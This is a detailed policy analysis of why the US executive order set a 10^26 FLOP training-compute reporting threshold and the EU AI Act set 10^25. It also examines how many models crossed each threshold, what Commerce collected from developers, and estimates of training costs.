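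Other thresholds would also have met the stated aim. A threshold of 5 × 10^25, for example, would have excluded GPT-4, and the next generation would have reached it sooner. The administration may have gone higher because nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute GPT-4's training had used. Epoch AI's interval runs up to 4.4 × 10^25, so a government that wanted to be sure of excluding GPT-4 needed a margin, and 10^26 is the first power of ten that provides one. This is a guess based on the numbers, since no official quoted in these reports explained why the administration chose 10^26 over nearby values.

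### What named officials said

The officials who spoke on the record explained why the government wanted reports and why it paid attention to computing power. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC the day after the signing that companies would be required to describe their safety precautions "and to allow us to judge whether that's enough". According to Henshall, she added that her department planned to hold the companies accountable.

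Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described the duty more mildly. "It doesn't limit what they can develop," he told the Washington AI Network (2024) in June of that year, and he added that the administration did not want to limit the potential of AI unduly. In his account the order built on voluntary commitments by 15 companies, which had promised to have their systems red-teamed before release and to publish reports on the results. The order used the Defense Production Act to make sure that they actually ran the tests, and to obtain much more detailed results than the public saw. That December, at an event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he said that the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI, including in the executive order". (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

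As far as anyone outside the laboratories could tell, the 10^26 threshold was above every model on the market when Biden signed the order, so no company had to report on a model it was already selling. That is consistent with a light touch. Platformer's reporter concluded that the order created more paperwork for developers but no real hurdles. But Buchanan was describing the order as a whole, and it is an inference that the administration chose 10^26 to spare existing products.

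Buchanan also explained why the government wanted the information. He told the CSIS audience that the American government had funded nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the early internet, so it had understood them and could shape them. Private companies paid for the leading AI models, and officials often knew less about them than the developers did. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, had attended the briefing before the order's release and described the same reasoning to Henshall. She said a few companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous, and the government was replying that it needed to know more.

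If the aim is to keep the government informed, it makes sense to start with models that do not exist yet. Officials could try GPT-4 and read what OpenAI and outside researchers had published about it, but they could not do the same for a model that a company was still planning. On this reasoning, a threshold just above the largest known model requires reports on the models the government knows least about. None of the quoted officials gave quite this explanation, but it fits both the reporting duty and the remark about the next generation.

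In an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan gave his own account of why the administration counted operations. He said he was convinced in 2020 by a paper on scaling laws, the formulas that describe how a model's errors decline as its developer adds compute, data and parameters. GPT-3 also convinced him that year, by showing that heavy spending on computing power produced more capable models. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that policymakers should shift their focus from data to computing power. He and several like-minded colleagues joined the White House in 2021, and in October 2022 the administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

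By the time of the order, people at the White House had been writing rules about computing power for more than a year and knew how hard it was to get the numbers right. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, given another chance, the team would have used its 2023 measure of chip performance in 2022. That experience may help explain why the order called for regular updates to its technical conditions, though Buchanan was talking about chips and did not draw the connection.

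The White House was not alone in supporting compute thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that various scholars and AI laboratories had backed them. It lists practical advantages, including that others can verify the amount of compute after training, and that a threshold can exclude small companies and academics because so much compute costs millions of dollars.

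The article includes an argument that would favour monitoring models larger than any yet built. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as training compute rises. The early models OpenAI trained while developing GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities arrive in the same way, tests on today's models will give little warning of them. Critics reply that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model that gets most digits of a sum right the same score as one that gets none, so steady progress looks like a leap. The article responds that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish how much larger than existing models a model should be before it is monitored.

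### The Commerce Department's reasons

The fullest official explanation of the reporting duty came eleven months after the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The bureau kept the order's 10^26 threshold without offering its own argument for it, but proposed raising the network speed in the order's definition of a large computing cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It invited comments on both the threshold and the network speed.

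Most of its reasoning concerned national defence. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models, the bureau wrote, and would need more capable ones to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know:

- how many American companies were building such models, or had the hardware to build them;
- how safe and reliable the models were, since the military could not use products that failed unpredictably;
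- how well companies protected them against cyberattack;
- what dangerous capabilities testers had found, so that the country could prepare for foreign adversaries and others who might use them.

These are reasons for collecting information about powerful models, and they would support a threshold of 3 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 about as well. The bureau had to argue in these terms because the rule relies on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Gregory Allen of CSIS made a similar point to Buchanan about the 2022 chip controls, saying that the law requires officials to publish the justifications that give them their powers, but not every reason they had in mind. Buchanan doubted that dense regulatory documents were the place to look for his explanation of the policy. The proposed rule is good evidence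 of what the bureau could defend in law, but weaker evidence of why the White House chose the figure.

The rule did set out how early warning would work. Every quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. A cluster at the order's threshold for clusters could finish such a run in about a month, so the government would normally hear of it well before it ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the purpose as assessing "defense-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI research and development".

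The bureau compared the figure with actual models only once, in a passage on small businesses. American agencies have to consider whether a new rule would burden small businesses. The bureau argued that this one would not, because the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" and only well-resourced technology companies could reach it. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It cited the April 2024 article by Rahman, Owen and You of Epoch AI for the comparison with existing models, so its public justification relied on the same outside estimates that everyone else used.

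In September 2024, the Commerce Department was still presenting the threshold as one that hardly any model had crossed. This matches what the unnamed officials had said in 2023 and is the closest thing to an on-the-record confirmation of their account. The high threshold also helped the bureau show that the rule would affect only a few large companies.

### California's argument for the same figure

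California State Senator Scott Wiener tried to connect 10^26 to evidence about harm. He sponsored Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. During the campaign over the bill, Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposed it. The Associated Press reported the letter in an article that ABC News ran as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*.

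Wiener defended the threshold as "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He wrote that testers had already checked the publicly released models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the bill would not cover those models. His argument therefore rests on the models below the threshold, in which testers had not found the worst dangers.

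This is a better argument than an appeal to a round number because it refers to actual tests. But it only gives a reason not to burden models of GPT-4's size. It doesn't cover models between the largest one tested and 10^26, or show whether a model above 10^26 would be dangerous. Wiener was also defending his own bill, and nothing in his letter shows that the White House had reasoned the same way a year earlier.

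According to the Associated Press, the people who drafted such rules regarded them as an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best current systems from a more powerful next generation. The AP also reports that some lawmakers and safety advocates saw 10^26 as a level of computing power that might let AI help create weapons of mass destruction or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. Separating one generation of models from the next requires knowing how large the current ones are, but identifying the point at which a model could help build a weapon would also require evidence about weapons.

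Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the California bill. He defended counting operations as the best measure available "by general consensus". Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought the measure had emerged in good faith before Biden's order but was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. Both were discussing whether to use compute as a measure, and a person can accept that while rejecting the 10^26 threshold.

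ABC News and CIO Dive both incorrectly described the threshold as operations per second. A machine that fast would be a million times as fast as the clusters that the order required owners to report. The Murphy Institute's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reproduces the Associated Press article with the figure correctly described as the total number of calculations used in training.

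### A threshold at the level of the best models

The European reasoning starts from Article 51, under which a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models. The article does not give a reason for setting the threshold at 10^25.

For the number itself, the main source is the European Commission, which has published several sets of questions and answers. One, from late 2024, accompanied the drafting of the code of practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* is a revision from spring 2025. Some of the changes bear on what the threshold was for:

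| | European Commission, late 2024 | European Commission, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that 10^25 should capture | "the most advanced models" | The same, explained as models that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced ones so far |
| Status of the figure | The Act "initially lays down" 10^25 | The Act "lays down" 10^25 |
| Examples of systemic risk | Help with chemical or biological weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale | Help with chemical or biological weapons; loss of control over autonomous models |
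| Examples of grounds for adding other models | Number of users, scalability, access to tools | The same, plus evaluations of capabilities |

The loss of "initially" changed little, since the Commission explains in both versions that it may update the figure. The shorter list of risks is a better fit for a threshold aimed at the most advanced models. To spread disinformation or discriminate against people on a large scale, a model needs many users but does not have to be among the world's best. Help with biological weapons depends much more on what the model can do. However, the Commission offered both lists only as examples and did not explain the edit.

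Both versions single out the leading models because they "are pushing the state of the art" and may therefore bring new risks. The Commission adds that the set of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts to more capable systems. On this view, a model that counts as a systemic risk at release could later lose that status without any change to the model itself, because better models have appeared and people have learned to cope with it.

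The Commission also mentions that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost an estimated tens of millions of euros, and that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. It does not give the cost as a reason for the threshold, but the estimate would have helped anyone defending the Act, because it meant that few start-ups or universities were likely to cross the threshold by accident. California's lawmakers wrote a cost condition into their bill, whereas the EU relied on the price of computing to exclude smaller developers.

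The Commission wrote all these questions and answers after the number was agreed. They are good evidence of how the Commission, which enforces the Act, understands the threshold, but weaker evidence of what the negotiators had in mind, because the European Parliament and the governments of the member states also negotiated the Act.

Buchanan also told the Washington AI Network that the Americans had talked to the Europeans "throughout the whole drafting of that law", and that the two sides probably disagreed in places. The Associated Press described the EU as following in Biden's footsteps when it wrote a compute threshold into the Act, and the order did come first, by about six weeks. Neither remark shows that the European negotiators chose 10^25 with 10^26 in mind.

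### Why the figures differ by a factor of ten

Together, these explanations suggest that the gap reflects less disagreement about danger than it first appears to. American officials considered how large the next generation of models would be, while European officials considered the size of the best current models. In late 2023 those sizes differed roughly tenfold. At the growth rate that Epoch AI measured, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months, so the two thresholds were about one generation of models apart.

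The duties attached to each threshold help explain why the two governments chose different thresholds, although no official quoted here made this argument. The American order mainly required companies to report information. If the administration had set the threshold at 10^25, its first reports would have covered GPT-4, which the public had been using since March 2023. The AI Act's duties are meant to make models safer, and they have little effect unless they apply to some model. If the negotiators had chosen 10^26 in December 2023, no publicly known model would have fallen into the EU's category of models with systemic risk.

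US and EU officials stressed that the thresholds would affect few companies. The Commerce Department estimated zero to 15, and the European Commission estimated a handful. The estimates were low because each threshold was at or above the compute used in the largest training runs at the time.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven:

| Reason | US figure of 10^26 | EU figure of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
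| Position relative to existing models | Documented, mainly through unnamed officials; the Commerce Department later confirmed that almost no model exceeded it | Documented in the Commission's questions and answers |
| Training compute as a sign of capability | Documented in Buchanan's account of his own thinking | Built into the presumption in Article 51 |
| Sparing smaller companies | Documented as an effect of the proposed rule, inferred as a motive | Inferred from the Commission's remark about cost |
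| Choice of an exact power of ten | Unexplained | Unexplained |
| Calculation of risk at the threshold | None in the order or the proposed rule | None in Article 51 or the questions and answers |

None of these documents contains a calculation of risk. To make one, officials would have had to choose a harm, such as help with a biological weapon, and measure how much help models of different sizes gave. They would then have had to estimate how the danger grew with training compute, decide how much of it to accept, and set the threshold at the corresponding number of operations. The result would probably not have been an exact power of ten, and two different powers of ten in Washington and Brussels would have been even less likely.

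The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the models dangerous enough to justify reporting, but it is doubtful that anyone could have done this in 2023. Henshall reported Scharre's view that experts did not know how. Scharre called computing power a "crude proxy" for the capabilities that worried policymakers. Both governments could find out roughly how large the leading models were, so they used that instead. Officials could have had an intelligible reason for the figures even if the figures are poor measures of risk.

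A threshold set by reference to other models can become outdated, because "the next generation" and "the most advanced models" refer to different models over time, while 10^26 and 10^25 stay fixed until somebody amends them. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest models in August 2025, when the European duties first applied, would use at least ten times as much compute as the largest models did when the negotiators agreed on the Act. A threshold set at the level of the best models of 2023 would then be far below the level of the best models available.

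## Did the 10^26 trigger bind anyone?

Biden's executive order was in force from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. In that time no company released a model that outsiders believed had used more than 10^26 operations, so the charge that the American threshold bound almost no one is correct for released models. The order also covered large computing clusters and training that companies were doing or planning, and by October 2024 companies had reported on both to the Commerce Department. xAI very probably trained a model past the threshold before Trump revoked the order.

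### No released model above the threshold

The day after Biden signed the order, the newsletter Understanding AI predicted it would have "little impact in the short term" (*Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*). No released model seemed to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies most likely to train one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, had also promised the White House that July to test their models before deploying them.

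In July 2024, Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, still knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 FLOP, whereas the European threshold had "immediate relevance" (*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*). Epoch AI also knew of none that October. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) consulted Epoch AI's database on 30 December 2024, three weeks before the order was revoked, and concluded in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the compute threshold did not subject any existing model to the order's oversight.

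These statements are not independent, because Heim and Koessler's charts use Epoch AI's data, Pistillo and Villalobos cite its database, and the Commerce Department relied on it too. Epoch AI can count only the models that companies announce, so the statements are not evidence about training runs still in progress. However, Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that one model had already passed the lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations.

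Most of these writers did not treat the empty category as a fault. The clearest complaint came from a reader commenting on *On the Executive Order*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog review of the order. The commenter called the threshold "unreasonably high" for a rule that only required companies to tell the government about a training run and its safety measures. The commenter argued that reporting would be a small burden on companies and that the government could learn a lot from it.

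The commenter also claimed that very few companies trained models above 10^20 FLOP, which is wrong. Heim and Koessler calculate that a single A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20. But the argument holds for a more realistic threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have covered released models from only four American companies by the end of 2024 (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta), with xAI's Grok-2 at about the threshold.

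Mowshowitz replied that a substantially lower threshold would have been a strategic error and hard to sell to the administration. He thought the reaction would have been bad if the order had immediately affected companies other than the major laboratories. Raul and Mushka's *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy* does describe a campaign against the order by people in Congress and industry who thought it was too powerful. But Mowshowitz's objection does not apply to a threshold of 3 × 10^25, which would have affected the major laboratories and hardly anyone else.

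### What the Commerce Department collected

The Commerce Department put the order's reporting duties into effect through a survey under the Defense Production Act. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at a Stanford event, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline.

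The Bureau of Industry and Security sent the mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, but it did not name them. In its press release that September, the bureau called the exercise a "pilot survey".

The best evidence that the order bound anyone comes from the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), which reports that developers had notified the department of their red-team test results, "their plans to train powerful models", and large clusters capable of such training. Companies had therefore answered a legal demand for information before anyone had released a model above the threshold.

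The department is praising its own work in this press release, which gives neither the number of companies nor the size of their planned runs. It therefore doesn't prove that any plan exceeded 10^26 operations. But it does mention test results, which must have come from smaller models if no finished model exceeded the threshold. The government seems to have learned about models below 10^26 because their developers were also planning larger ones.

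GPT-4's reported 25,000 A100 chips had a combined theoretical maximum of 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 8 per cent of the 10^20 threshold that Biden's order set for computing clusters. Nvidia's newer H100 can perform about 989 trillion such operations per second, so a company would need roughly 101,000 of them to reach the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic the H100 is twice as fast, and about 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify a precision, but it counted integer as well as floating-point operations, which suggests that a company should use the higher speed. At either precision, only a few companies could have owned such a cluster in 2024.

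The survey took place once, while the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". The bureau's proposed rule of September 2024 was meant to fill that gap with quarterly notices of large runs and clusters. The text in the Federal Register sets out what would follow a notice:

- The bureau sends detailed questions, which the company must answer within 30 days.
- The company has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.
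- A company with nothing further to report confirms this each quarter, for seven quarters.

The bureau expected new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this paperwork. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which works out to about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic price for renting chips. A developer seems very unlikely to shrink such a run to avoid the paperwork.

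The estimate of zero to 15 companies is oddly vague for an agency that had already run a mandatory survey. Its lower end is hard to reconcile with the department's statement a month later that companies had reported large clusters. The bureau may have chosen a wide range to protect confidential answers, but it did not explain the choice.

The bureau's proposed definitions would also have settled whether the order included fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos found the order unclear on this point. They warned that a developer could stop the main training below the threshold and then improve the model with extensive fine-tuning. The bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named fine-tuning as an example.

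The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order three months later, so the quarterly system never started.

### Grok-3

Grok-3 came out within weeks of the revocation. It is the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its training compute is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the estimate high-precision.

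Elon Musk gave a lower multiple than the one behind that estimate. Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* that he announced pre-training was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2 is 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still three times the American threshold. By Musk's multiple, Grok-3 would fall below 10^26 only if Grok-2 had used less than 10^25 FLOP. But xAI said that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4, which is usually estimated to have used more than twice that amount.

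Musk made his announcement in early January 2025, while the order was still in force. The start date is less certain, but the hardware gives a rough idea. Tom's Hardware linked the run to xAI's cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster would perform:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP takes nearly four and a half months, and 3.0 × 10^26 takes about three. To finish in early January, xAI would have started the run between late August and early October 2024. It would have passed 10^26 about 29 days later, between late September and early November. The run could have started later if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, and must have started earlier if it used fewer chips.

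Pistillo and Villalobos were therefore right that no known model exceeded the threshold on 30 December 2024, but xAI had probably passed it weeks or months before. Because the rule applied during training, a list of released models reveals little about whom it bound. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, describes Biden's order as having compelled developers to notify the government "prior to training".

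There is no public record that xAI reported the run. This is little evidence that it didn't, because the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. xAI may have reported everything the department asked for.

The department may also never have asked xAI about the run. Its survey went out about seven months before the earliest likely start, and it is not known whether xAI received it or already had plans to declare. If the proposed rule had been in force by the summer of 2024, xAI would have had to notify the bureau by 15 July of a run planned for that autumn.

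### Did the next generation cross the threshold?

An unnamed official had told journalists that the order would cover the next generation of models. Scientific American wrote soon after the signing that the rule "will likely apply to the next version of OpenAI's GPT". In October 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 or 2025 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year.

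Epoch AI's forecast was correct, since Grok-3 arrived in February 2025. The picture for the other leading developers is mixed. All the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
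| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | about 5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | No figure; very likely less than GPT-4.5 | Probably below 1 |

Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4 is little more than a guess. Epoch reasoned that the model was larger than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable to Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, and gave a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^26.

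GPT-4.5 matters most for the forecast because it was the direct successor to the models that officials had in mind. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about two thirds of the threshold. But the estimate appears to be based on test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and GPT-4.5 would reach 10^26 FLOP if the estimate were too low by a factor of only 1.6.

Other evidence suggests a higher figure for GPT-4.5. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI itself later put the cost of GPT-4.5's pre-training at around $200 million and the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million. If OpenAI and xAI paid the same price per operation, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI offered these costs as rough illustrations, but they imply a figure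 much closer to the tenfold estimate than to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

GPT-4.5 may therefore have crossed the threshold. OpenAI released it in February 2025, so it probably did most of the training while the order was in force. That would make it a second run the order covered, and again there is no public record of a report.

The forecast failed more clearly with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute (under about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP). Meta's largest project, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of its training compute was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

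The largest training runs passed 10^26 FLOP roughly a year later than the growth trend from GPT-4 suggested. But a company could build one of the world's best models in 2025 without reaching that threshold. The officials had apparently expected the best models to come from the largest runs.

### Why some flagship models did not grow

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend, ten times the American threshold.

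The main reason for the break was that developers found a way to improve models with less compute. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Then researchers found better methods for the later stage, post-training, which produced the "reasoning" models. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

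In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and the training compute falls by about the same proportion. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is approximate and varies from one test to another.

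OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and computing power for the necessary experiments, and perhaps the training data. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster". A smaller GPT-5 was quicker to finish and cheaper to run.

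Larger models were still improving, but companies had found better uses for the money than more pre-training. To test whether scale still helped, tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months of each other, so differences in training technique should be small. tmychow extrapolated the relationship between their compute and test scores, and GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted.

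They did not cut their computing budgets either. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted. A threshold based on the compute used to train a single model does not measure that growth.

### A threshold meant to start empty

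Heim and Koessler give reasons for setting a threshold above every existing model. They argue that models larger than any yet built are the most important to cover, because their dangerous abilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. Such a threshold lets the government see new problems early and burdens few companies, but it may miss a risky model that already exists.

On this argument, the absence of any model above 10^26 FLOP on 30 October 2023 does not count against the threshold. But the threshold could serve as a warning only if larger models eventually reached it and the government heard about them early enough to respond.

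Grok-3 probably passed 10^26 FLOP about a year after Biden signed the order, and GPT-4.5 may have passed it too. There is less evidence that the government heard about them in time. Companies reported plans and computing clusters in response to the 2024 survey, but nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether those plans included either model. There is also no public account of officials making a decision because of a report.

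Another of Heim and Koessler's arguments supports the critics. They hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have a higher threshold so that they fall on fewer companies. By that principle, a duty merely to report could have had a lower threshold. The United States combined the lighter duties with the higher threshold, and the EU did the reverse. One reader of Mowshowitz's review guessed that the administration would later attach stricter rules to the same threshold, which would explain the choice, but Trump revoked the order before that could happen.

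For models in use in 2024, the government relied on developers' cooperation. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with leading developers that did not involve the threshold. By the order's first anniversary, it had tested one new model before release. Compulsory reporting was more useful for information that companies had less reason to volunteer, such as their plans for future training runs and the location of their clusters.

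The duty would have applied to more companies if it had lasted. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 for the later date. Epoch assumed that training compute would keep growing quickly, and the smaller flagship models of 2025 are a reason to favour the low end. Even 10 models would have been enough to test the reporting system properly, which the January 2024 survey could not do.

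## Did the 10^25 presumption capture too many models?

Critics of the European threshold say that 10^25 FLOP captures too many models, while critics of the American one say it captures too few. Epoch AI estimates that 4 models had reached 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, 21 by the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025. A count of 33 is hard to reconcile with the aim of capturing only the most advanced models, so the complaint is largely right about the number of models. It is weaker about the number of companies, because only 12 developers trained those 33 models. The Act's duties also did not yet apply to most of these models in December 2026, because providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

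### From four models to 33

Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP has no release dates. Sorting its entries by the year in which developers released or announced them gives these running totals:

| Date | Models | Developers | Developers that joined since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | OpenAI, Google, Inflection AI |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 11 | Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Saudi Aramco |
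| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 | Huawei |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives similar totals of 4 models for the end of 2023, 24 for the end of 2024 and about 30 for April 2025. It cites Epoch AI for the 2024 figure, so that figure is not an independent check. The difference of three models at the end of 2024 may come from later changes to Epoch AI's estimates.

Most people would not associate some of the developers with the most advanced AI. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, but it trained Nemotron-4 340B with an estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, has two models on the list, GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus. Saudi Aramco, an oil company, is also on the list. Mistral AI, which has two models, is the only developer based in the EU. Microsoft is absent, although Epoch AI reviewed its releases. Epoch AI also looked for audio, biology, game-playing and image-generating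 models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so the list consists of language models and three video generators.

Eight new developers joined the list in 2024. In the first half of 2025, the list gained 12 models but only one new developer, Huawei, whose Pangu Ultra is barely above the threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models.

The total could be too high or too low. Six of the models have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so even if the estimates are only slightly off, the true figure for any of them could be below the threshold. Without those six, the list would have 27 models from nine developers, and Inflection AI, Saudi Aramco and Huawei would drop out. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. Adding all of them would raise the total to 55.

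The number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises mainly because the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. At the end of 2023, the threshold was about a fifth of the estimated compute of the largest known model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, it was about 1/46 of the largest known model's estimated compute, so a company no longer had to be near the front of the field to reach it.

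Epoch AI's page still listed 33 models in November 2026. The true total is higher because the list omits Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about fifty times the threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate.

### Clark's estimate of the cost

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, foresaw the problem in March 2024, just before most of this growth. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out how much a company would have to spend on computing to reach each threshold. He assumed that it rented Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour, trained in 8-bit arithmetic and achieved 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so each chip would deliver:

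(2 × 10^15) × 0.40 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.47 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million. Clark multiplied the cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and other mishaps, which gave $10.4 million. The same calculation for 10^26 FLOP gives $104 million.

The European Commission estimated that training a model at the European threshold costs "tens of millions of Euros", citing Epoch AI's research on training costs. That makes the threshold sound more exclusive than Clark's estimate of $10 million does. Much of the gap arises because Clark assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which he noted Inflection AI had used. Erben and colleagues describe 16-bit arithmetic as the industry standard, at least among companies that disclose their methods. An H100 runs about half as fast in 16-bit, which roughly doubles the cost.

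The table compares several estimates of the cost of 10^25 FLOP. The second row scales down Clark's calculation for 10^26 FLOP on the older A100 chip, and the third changes only the arithmetic in his main example.

| Assumptions | Cost of the computing | With Clark's allowance for mishaps |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, 40% of peak, $2 an hour (Clark) | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
| A100, 16-bit, 60% of peak, $0.80 an hour (Clark, scaled down) | $11.9 million | $17.8 million |
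| H100, 16-bit, 40% of peak, $2 an hour | $14.0 million | $21 million |

The reported cost of Mistral Large, at most 20 million euros, is closer to the higher figures. Clark's $10 million therefore seems to be the price for an efficient company with cheap chips. A typical company in early 2024 would probably have paid about $20 million, the bottom of the Commission's range.

The price of a given amount of training compute has also been falling. In its projections of model counts, Epoch AI assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year while spending on the hardware grows about threefold. Longer training runs and chips that do more work per dollar account for the difference. The Commission's remarks suggest that the rule relies on cost to keep smaller companies out. If so, it excludes fewer of them each year.

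### Was Clark's prediction right?

Clark concluded from these costs that 10^25 "probably hits more companies than regulators anticipate". He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, including European ones such as Mistral AI. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and AI systems than it had expected when it drafted the law.

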